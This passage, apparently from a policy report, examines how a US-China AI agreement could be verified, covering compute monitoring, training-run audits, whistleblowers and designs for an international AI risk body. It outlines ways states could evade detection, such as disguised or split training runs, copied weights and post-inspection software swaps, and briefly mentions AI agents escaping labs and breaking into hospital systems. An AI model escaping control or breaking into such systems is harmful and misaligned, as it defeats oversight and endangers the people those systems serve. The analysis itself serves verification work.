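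Their method caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise they found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The run in the example would then need about 620,000 chips and 870 MW, so disguising it from the meter would make the data centre even easier to see from space. The result applies only to training in which the chips work in step, and a government might invent better disguises than the researchers did.

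*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another device, a gateway on a data centre's cables that would give all data entering or leaving a time stamp and a hash. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but it does not reveal the content. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the hashes. The gateway is so far only a schematic design.

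*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would record activity and enforce agreed rules. According to the paper, checks on exported chips will probably be among the first uses, partly because only the exporting government has to trust the device. In a treaty, both sides would have to trust it. Beijing would fear that an American-designed device contained a hidden off switch, and Washington would fear that Chinese engineers had found a way to bypass it. Requiring both governments to approve any shutdown would ease Beijing's fear, but it would also let a government that broke the agreement block a shutdown meant to punish it.

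Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might need one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. None of these devices is ready to support a treaty between governments that expect each other to cheat.

### Proofs about a training run

Inspectors could check a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating randomly chosen parts of the run. They would start from one saved version of the weights, train on the recorded data and see whether they got approximately the next saved version. Repeating a few segments takes far less computing than repeating the whole run, and a developer that claimed to have used less compute or different data than it did would risk being caught.

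A developer could let a rival's officials inspect its model without handing over the weights. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the machines and make sure nobody had tampered with them, while the developer's side would control everything that left the room. If only a "pass" or "fail" result could leave, inspectors would learn little else. The INF missile sensor was similar, in that it was used to settle a single question without revealing other secrets.

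A clever developer may still be able to fake a record that passes, and researchers have only partial defences against this. Mathematical proofs, which would not require anyone to repeat the training, were far too slow for leading models when Shavit wrote. The UK AI Security Institute has tried private testing in a small pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, which used a chip's security features to keep each side's information from the other. Those partners wanted the test to work, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the method would work against a hostile government.

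### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who can reveal violations that instruments miss. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models, not counting many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers. Governments could also agree to let employees report violations privately to inspectors, with rewards for reporting and regular in-person meetings to make it harder for an employer to silence them.

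Suppose each person who knows about a violation independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 94% if 287 people know (1 − 0.99²⁸⁷), but only about 10% if ten people know. These figures are invented, but they show why a government that planned to cheat would use a small, carefully chosen team. AI systems that write code and run experiments would help it keep the team small.

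Interviews and reporting schemes need no new technology, and governments could start them quickly. But it is doubtful that they would work between Washington and Beijing. An engineer who reported a secret state project to a rival's inspectors would risk a long prison sentence in either country, even if the agreement promised protection.

Each government would also keep spying, with or without an agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. Smaller countries could take some comfort from American and Chinese agencies watching each other. But an agency may refuse to publish its evidence to protect a source, which makes it hard to convince anyone else.

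### What would still escape

A developer can split a run among many sites. The 320,000 chips in the example could go to 64 sites of 5,000 chips each, with each site drawing only 7 MW. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that newer training methods, which need much less communication between sites, make runs harder to detect and shut down. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), some of these methods can make each site's activity look like ordinary computing. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, though, so a good register could still show that 320,000 were missing. For the same reason, Kryś and colleagues think export controls remain relevant. A developer could also spread the same run over a year instead of 90 days, which would reduce the requirement to about 79,000 chips and 110 MW.

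Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. If the requirement halved every year, the model in the example would need about 14 MW after five years and 7 MW after six. A newcomer might not have to wait that long. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used less than a hundredth of the compute. A hundredth of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more companies and smaller buildings under inspection. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will hold forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

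A trained model's weights are a file. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Shavit acknowledged that people could copy the weights from an illegal training run without being detected. An inspector who discovered the run a month after it ended could shut down the data centre but could not be sure of finding every copy.

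Using a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, and the chips don't need such fast connections to each other. *Beyond Training* concludes that when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no shared system to monitor. Governments could still watch services with millions of users. Of the methods described here, only spies and informants could detect a small group using a downloaded model to plan an attack. Shavit considered it unacceptable to police people's personal computers.

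How much these gaps matter depends on the agreement. A ceiling that slows the race between the largest American and Chinese companies could still work despite some small violations, since a hidden 5 MW site would not put either country far ahead. But a single copied file could defeat an agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists.

### Would anyone act on a violation?

Sceptics of arms control doubt that better detection would solve much. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the process, and so keeps to an agreement long after its opponent has stopped. The record since the Cold War gives sceptics some support. Inspections did not stop the parties from abandoning the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The American Academy of Arts and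 Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists all three as abandoned before Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures in 2023.

However, the INF Treaty lasted three decades and eliminated its class of missiles, so an agreement can be worth having even if it eventually ends. The sceptics' argument is stronger for AI because a violator could gain an advantage much faster. A 90-day run could start and finish between two annual inspections, and American models lead by six to eight months, which leaves little time to argue over ambiguous evidence. The parties would have to agree beforehand on escalating responses, for example a request for an explanation, then a special inspection, then a temporary shutdown of the data centre in question. Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps.

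Rivals must also be open to a deal before the technical details of enforcement matter, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. That openness can come unexpectedly. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, says that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. Verification research takes years, so it makes sense to do it before such a moment arrives.

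### Why the Shenzhen pledge is so hard to check

According to Bessent, the November pledge was that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The methods above would hardly help, because they detect large amounts of hardware, and a system that picks targets may run on a few chips in a truck or a ship. Baker and colleagues exclude such small-scale uses from their scope.

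The hardware would also look the same whether or not a country kept the pledge. A software change can turn a system that recommends a strike and waits for an officer's approval into one that strikes by itself. The armed forces could show inspectors the first version and install the second after they left.

Coe and Vaynman's dilemma is most severe here. To prove that people make the decisions, a government would have to show who approves an attack, how orders reach the troops and how long the process takes. An enemy could use that information to strike before the government could respond. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to reveal it, even if it intends to keep the agreement.

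Each side could still get partial evidence. Each government could publish the military rules that reserve particular decisions for people, and name the rank of the officer who must make them. Thousands of officers train on such rules, so a government that published false ones would find it hard to hide the real ones from foreign intelligence. The two armed forces could also work through hypothetical crises together and explain when a person would have to decide. Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, so the exercise would be useful even if it proved nothing about compliance.

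A more ambitious option would use hashes to protect records of military decisions. After each operation, a military system could log who approved what and when, keep the log secret, and send only its hash to the other side or to a neutral country. If a disputed attack later threatened to start a war, the government could choose to open the log, and whoever held the hash could check that the log hadn't been changed since. The log might show, for example, that an officer approved 200 targets in ten minutes, an average of three seconds for each. But nobody could force a government to open its log, and a government could write a false log before sending the hash.

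## Should a shared body on AI risk include China, and in what form?

A shared AI risk body is a standing international institution in which states jointly assess, report on, set rules for or inspect dangerous AI. How much China's membership matters depends on what the body does. Scientists could assess the risks without Chinese colleagues, though less well, but a limit on the largest training runs would achieve little without China. Governments also disagree about who should build such a body, and the US government does not want a global one.

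### A universal body under the United Nations

China argues that AI affects every country, so every country should help write the rules. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). China's 2023 initiative backed UN talks on "an international institution to govern AI", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research group that warns that AI could cause human extinction. A later Chinese white paper again called for a global AI organisation and a larger say for developing countries, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*.

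UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar case in Shanghai in July, saying AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as KBC reported. The argument is strongest for countries that could suffer harm from systems they did not build, as Australia did in the Medicare break-in. Their interest is clear from the General Assembly's general debate in September, where AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

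A universal body also requires less political agreement in advance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts it with a club, which states join because they already share a commitment, such as to human rights. Joining a universal body would not require China to accept Western political ideas or the United States to endorse China's.

A seat on a UN body does not guarantee influence. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that some states take a much smaller part in the UN's AI work than others, partly because of UN procedures and differences in diplomatic capacity. A UN body would also normally exclude Taiwan and its chipmakers, so it would struggle to keep a register of chips.

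On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the most detailed proposal for a UN institution, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The joint appeal asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It also calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, and the appeal sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

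China supports a UN role in AI governance, but it has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Its support for "global governance" is therefore weak evidence that it would accept verification.

### A US-China core that others join later

The United States and China can reach an agreement faster than all 193 UN member states can, and they have jurisdiction over most frontier developers. According to the UN scientific panel's figures, a pact between them would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The 20 countries behind the September call could cover at most about 10% on their own.

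Both presidents have said things that support this approach. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". It also reports that on 16 November, three days before the two presidents met, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Qiushi did not call for a slowdown. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view.

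Experts from the United States and China have suggested possible terms for a core agreement. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategic infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same phrase for different practices. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

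The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for starting with two powers. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and almost every country eventually joined. China was one of the slowest to join. It denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their nuclear monopoly and stayed out until 1992.

### States that fear a deal over their heads

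Many governments now see the United States and China much as China saw the superpowers then. In *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026), an Indian commentator calls the incident channel "a duopoly's switchboard" that leaves the UN's other 191 members "listening for the ring". He fears that talks about strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else.

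European writers have the same worry, which the economist Alicia García Herrero calls the "N-2 problem". In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), she writes that the September summit showed that neither the US nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met as a group in Shenzhen in November. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman called that meeting "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" because smaller countries are already dangerously dependent on the great powers.

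Other countries' dependence on American and Chinese AI gives the two powers leverage. Together, the United States and China released 73 leading models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. The paper adds that Washington has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. *Capability club* recommends that the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and others pool money and research. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that such countries can keep some control over their technology only if they work together.

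For now, there is little danger that the US and China will agree on AI rules for the whole world. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan told AFP an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A more realistic concern is that the two countries will set the definitions. If they decide that an incident counts only when it threatens one of them, other countries may find that definition hard to change later. The Tribune therefore advises India to use its position as a market both powers want, and to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now.

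### A club that admits China on conditions

American allies already test models together, so they could start work without waiting for a UN vote. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, a vice president of OpenAI, suggested linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes to form a US-led body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He proposed that "countries around the world, including China, potentially participate", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The idea could still be sound even though OpenAI would gain from rules that also bound its Chinese competitors.

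A club is attractive because it can set conditions for membership. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a version in which an international organisation would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. China would then have a commercial reason to meet the standard. A club could reasonably ask China to report incidents, to let a competent institute test models before release, and to hold back the weights of any model that failed.

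According to CNA, China Daily responded to a recent proposal for American AI companies to coordinate on slowing down by comparing it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Beijing could say the same of a body built by US allies. China would have to accept standards it did not help to write, and it might suspect that the members would add conditions whenever it met the existing ones. The founders could answer part of this objection by publishing the conditions at the start and applying them to themselves.

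### No shared body at all

The Trump administration argues that elected governments should make AI rules for their own people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He also urged other countries to regulate AI for themselves (Yeni Şafak, *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*). National governments answer to their voters and can change a bad rule quickly, while a global body might give Beijing influence over American companies. If the United States stays ahead in AI, it can find dangerous capabilities first and prepare defences.

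The last argument depends on the length of the lead. Six to eight months may be enough to repair software flaws that a new American model has found, but it is not enough to rebuild a hospital system or develop a vaccine. The case for national rules would also be stronger if the United States had a federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI. The threatened state would try to disrupt the rival's project first, beginning with spying and covert cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of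 mutual assured destruction. A government that expects its bid for dominance to be sabotaged has little reason to make one. The approach requires neither trust nor inspectors, and it fits how governments already behave.

However, to deter a rival, a government would have to know when the rival's training run was close to a dangerous level. Inspectors face the same problem, but the government would have to solve it without access to the site. It could attack because of a false report, just as American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of one. A country whose data centre failed by accident might also suspect sabotage. Deterrence would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's systems, because nobody would be seeking dominance. Governments that relied on deterrence would therefore have more need of an incident channel.

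### What each kind of body would ask of China

| Function | What China would disclose | What it would gain | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Research and test results it is willing to publish | A say in how scientists describe the risks | Reports would know less about Chinese models, and Beijing could dismiss them |
| Incident register | Accidents, with sensitive details removed | Warnings about failures its own companies might repeat | Members would miss accidents inside China |
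| Joint testing | Test methods and, for unreleased models, access | Results that foreign customers trust | Others could test only the models they can download or use online |
| Certification | Companies' safety procedures and audit records | Easier access to foreign markets | Buyers might face two sets of certificates |
| Inspection | Data centres, chips and what they are doing | The same view of American data centres | No limit on the largest training runs would last |

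**Scientific assessment** requires the least from China, and Chinese experts already take part in it. The body could work like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research and leaves decisions to governments.

Companies or governments would send reports to an incident register once the danger had passed, unlike the urgent channel between Washington and Beijing. Specialists would look for patterns in the reports, such as the same kind of agent escaping from several laboratories. China would gain most from reading reports of American accidents, which are the best documented so far. Members could remove company names without losing much of the technical lesson.

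How much outsiders gain from **joint testing** depends on whether Chinese companies keep publishing model weights. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 without Beijing's help. They could not have examined a model that Moonshot kept on its own servers and refused to let them use. If more Chinese companies stop publishing weights, only China will be able to grant access to their models.

**Certification** would make companies show that they follow agreed procedures, such as testing a model before release. It reveals less than inspection, but its reliability depends on the auditor. China would probably insist that Chinese auditors examine Chinese companies. Other members could accept this if they were allowed to repeat a sample of the tests.

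Comparisons with the IAEA mislead most on inspection. The agency was designed mainly to check countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so each lets inspectors into only some of its civilian nuclear sites. A copy of that system for AI would inspect Kenya and Singapore thoroughly and the two leading AI powers very little, so an AI inspectorate would have to begin with the members strongest in AI.

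### How China behaved in other regimes

| Regime | When China joined | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1984, 27 years after the agency began | Civilian nuclear expertise and a say in the rules | Inspections at civilian sites that it lists itself |
| Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 1991, four years after governments adopted it | Money for new technology and extra time | An end to making the listed chemicals |
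| World Trade Organization (WTO) | 2001, after 15 years of talks | Stable access to foreign markets | Lower tariffs, regular reviews and special limits on its exports |

China slowly became more committed to nuclear controls after it joined the IAEA. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty eight years later. In 1996, after a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, the Chinese government promised not to help nuclear sites that the IAEA did not inspect. Membership gave other governments a standard to hold China to, though American pressure also contributed.

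The Montreal Protocol shows that funding and trade restrictions can persuade China to join a treaty. China refused to sign in 1987, when it was poor and wanted millions of refrigerators. It joined after richer countries created a fund in 1990 to pay for substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it.

The protocol also shows how China can break a rule after joining. China had officially stopped making CFC-11, a banned gas used in insulating foam, but global emissions began to rise after 2012. In 2019 scientists used measuring stations outside China, in South Korea and Japan, to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Membership gave Beijing a reason to enforce the rule, and Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, after which emissions fell.

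Washington's experience with China in the WTO was more disappointing. China cut tariffs and changed thousands of laws, but the state kept subsidising and directing much of the economy. In 2018 the US trade representative's office told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry on those terms. A shared body on AI should therefore seek duties that outsiders can observe, such as answering a notice within an hour, rather than promises about how China will govern itself.

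A shared duty to report can also fail under political pressure. China is bound by the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. In 2021 its officials gave a WHO-led team summaries of early COVID-19 cases but withheld the raw data the team had requested, according to one team member. Officials could likewise withhold data about an AI incident that embarrassed the party leadership.

### Do rules without China only move the risk?

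*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in the Indian Express, makes the most direct case for including China. It argues that software in many Asian, African and Latin American countries already relies on Chinese open-weight models, which rules for Western companies alone would not cover. If the United States and its allies delayed a dangerous model, a Chinese company could release a similar one about six to eight months later. Customers unwilling to wait or pay more could also switch to Chinese models.

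This argument is right about models that anyone can download, but it proves less than its supporters suggest. The known break-ins of 2026 came from American companies' systems, so better controls in the United States could have prevented them whatever China did. Rules that don't include China can also allow time to repair software before criminals get similar tools. Their main weakness is that they can't keep a capability out of circulation permanently.

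### Would membership leak technology?

Whether a shared body on AI risk should include China depends on what its members would share. American companies complained for years that China obtained their technology after joining the WTO. China did this mainly through joint ventures in China and theft, and WTO meetings did not require anyone to hand over designs. A science panel or incident register would carry a similarly small risk of transferring technology, as long as members removed details of security flaws.

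Joint tests are riskier because they can expose test questions about hacking and give a rival prolonged access to a model. Two institutes could instead each test the same published model with their own questions and compare the scores. If the scores agreed, the institutes would know their methods matched without sharing their questions.

Inspection could reveal the most, so it should come late in any plan. Objecting to inspectors in data centres is not a good reason to exclude Chinese scientists from a panel.

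### Would China have a veto?

China could block decisions if every member had to agree. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, decides by consensus, and China has opposed India's membership since India applied in 2016. China and Russia have also repeatedly blocked new protected areas in the seas around Antarctica.

Invented figures can illustrate the risk. If each of 29 members independently has a 5% chance of opposing a proposal, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95²⁹, or 23%. Adding China, with a 50% chance of objecting, lowers this to 11%. The proposal would probably fail even without China, because a single objection can block it. Under a two-thirds majority rule, it would almost always pass with or without China.

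China already belongs to bodies that can act over a member's objection. The IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2022 even though China and Russia voted against doing so. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Countries other than China also obstruct shared bodies. The United States disabled the WTO's appeals court in 2019 by refusing for years to approve new judges.

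Majority voting has a drawback, since neither the United States nor China would let others vote to inspect its data centres. A body could decide technical questions by majority, such as how to classify an incident, and require both countries' consent before it limited training, so that delay would affect only the strongest measures.

### Does early exclusion create rival blocs?

Two groups are already forming. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June 2026 supporting fast AI growth. By November, 38 governments had signed up to China's WAICO. But the groups overlap. Kenya belongs to the allied network of AI safety institutes, signed the WAICO agreement and endorsed the September call. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica and also endorsed the call.

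The history of cyber rules suggests that separate groups need not remain hostile. According to The Indian Express, UN experts agreed on 11 norms for cyberspace in 2015 but deadlocked in 2017. The next year, the General Assembly set up two competing groups, one sponsored by Russia and open to all members, the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and a single permanent forum has since replaced the Russian-sponsored group. However, the norms remain non-binding, and AI developers can produce several generations of models in far less time than this process took.

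Another useful comparison is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing founded partly because China had too few votes at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Washington discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany and others did so anyway. The new bank adopted rules much like those of existing lenders and financed many early projects jointly with the World Bank. Rival institutions are most likely to work together when they have members in common and similar technical rules. WAICO shares members with its rivals but has not yet shown that its technical rules will be similar to theirs.

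Excluding China would therefore not necessarily divide the world, but it does more harm as each side writes its own standards. Common definitions and report formats are easiest to agree on before companies and regulators have built their systems around different ones.

### A staged path

The arguments above favour starting with the tasks that reveal least and adding harder ones only when the earlier ones work.

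| Step | Who takes part | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident channel | The United States and China | Each names a duty desk that answers at all hours |
| 2. Incident register | Any country that requires its companies to report | Washington and Beijing have exchanged real notices and agreed on what counts |
| 3. Joint testing | The network of safety institutes and a Chinese institute | The Chinese institute has its own staff and budget, and can obtain models |
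| 4. Common rules before release | Countries with frontier developers or large markets | Different laboratories get the same test results, and governments can stop a release |
| 5. Inspection | The United States and China first, with inspectors from other countries | Trials have shown that the checks work without exposing weights |

The first step needs little trust, because each government decides what to send. Washington and Beijing could address much of smaller states' concern by promising to warn any third country affected by the same incident.

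The second step requires domestic laws because, as Paul Triolo told VOA, companies first have to report to their own governments. A register would also let other countries help shape the definitions. If the United States failed to pass such a law, its allies and China could start with their own reports, though these would probably leave out the most important accidents.

China does not yet clearly meet the condition for joint testing. In 2025 its AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a better partner if Beijing gave it authority to obtain companies' unreleased models. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The warning also applies to the US Center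 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which needs companies' consent to test their models.

Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, that rules for AI models before release are the natural next subject for US-China talks after incident notices, which work only once something has gone wrong. Trump's opposition to mandatory limits makes agreement on such rules unlikely under his administration. Other governments could still agree that companies must pass common tests before selling to them, and apply this requirement equally to American and Chinese models. A large enough group of buyers would give companies in both countries a reason to comply.

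Inspection would be justified only if tests showed that the next generation of models could cause harm too severe or too sudden to repair. Even then, both powers would have to believe that an uncontrolled race was more dangerous than letting inspectors see their data centres. They could prepare by testing inspection methods at a small data centre in a third country that holds no valuable models. Singapore, which has endorsed the September call and keeps close ties with both governments, would be an obvious host.

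A country that fails to meet a condition should lose access only to the activities that depend on it. If Beijing refused to let anyone test an unreleased model, the other members could exclude China from joint testing and still share incident reports with it. They should also state what China would have to do to rejoin the testing. China waited 15 years to join the WTO, but leading AI models improve within months, so conditions that nobody can meet quickly would amount to permanent exclusion.
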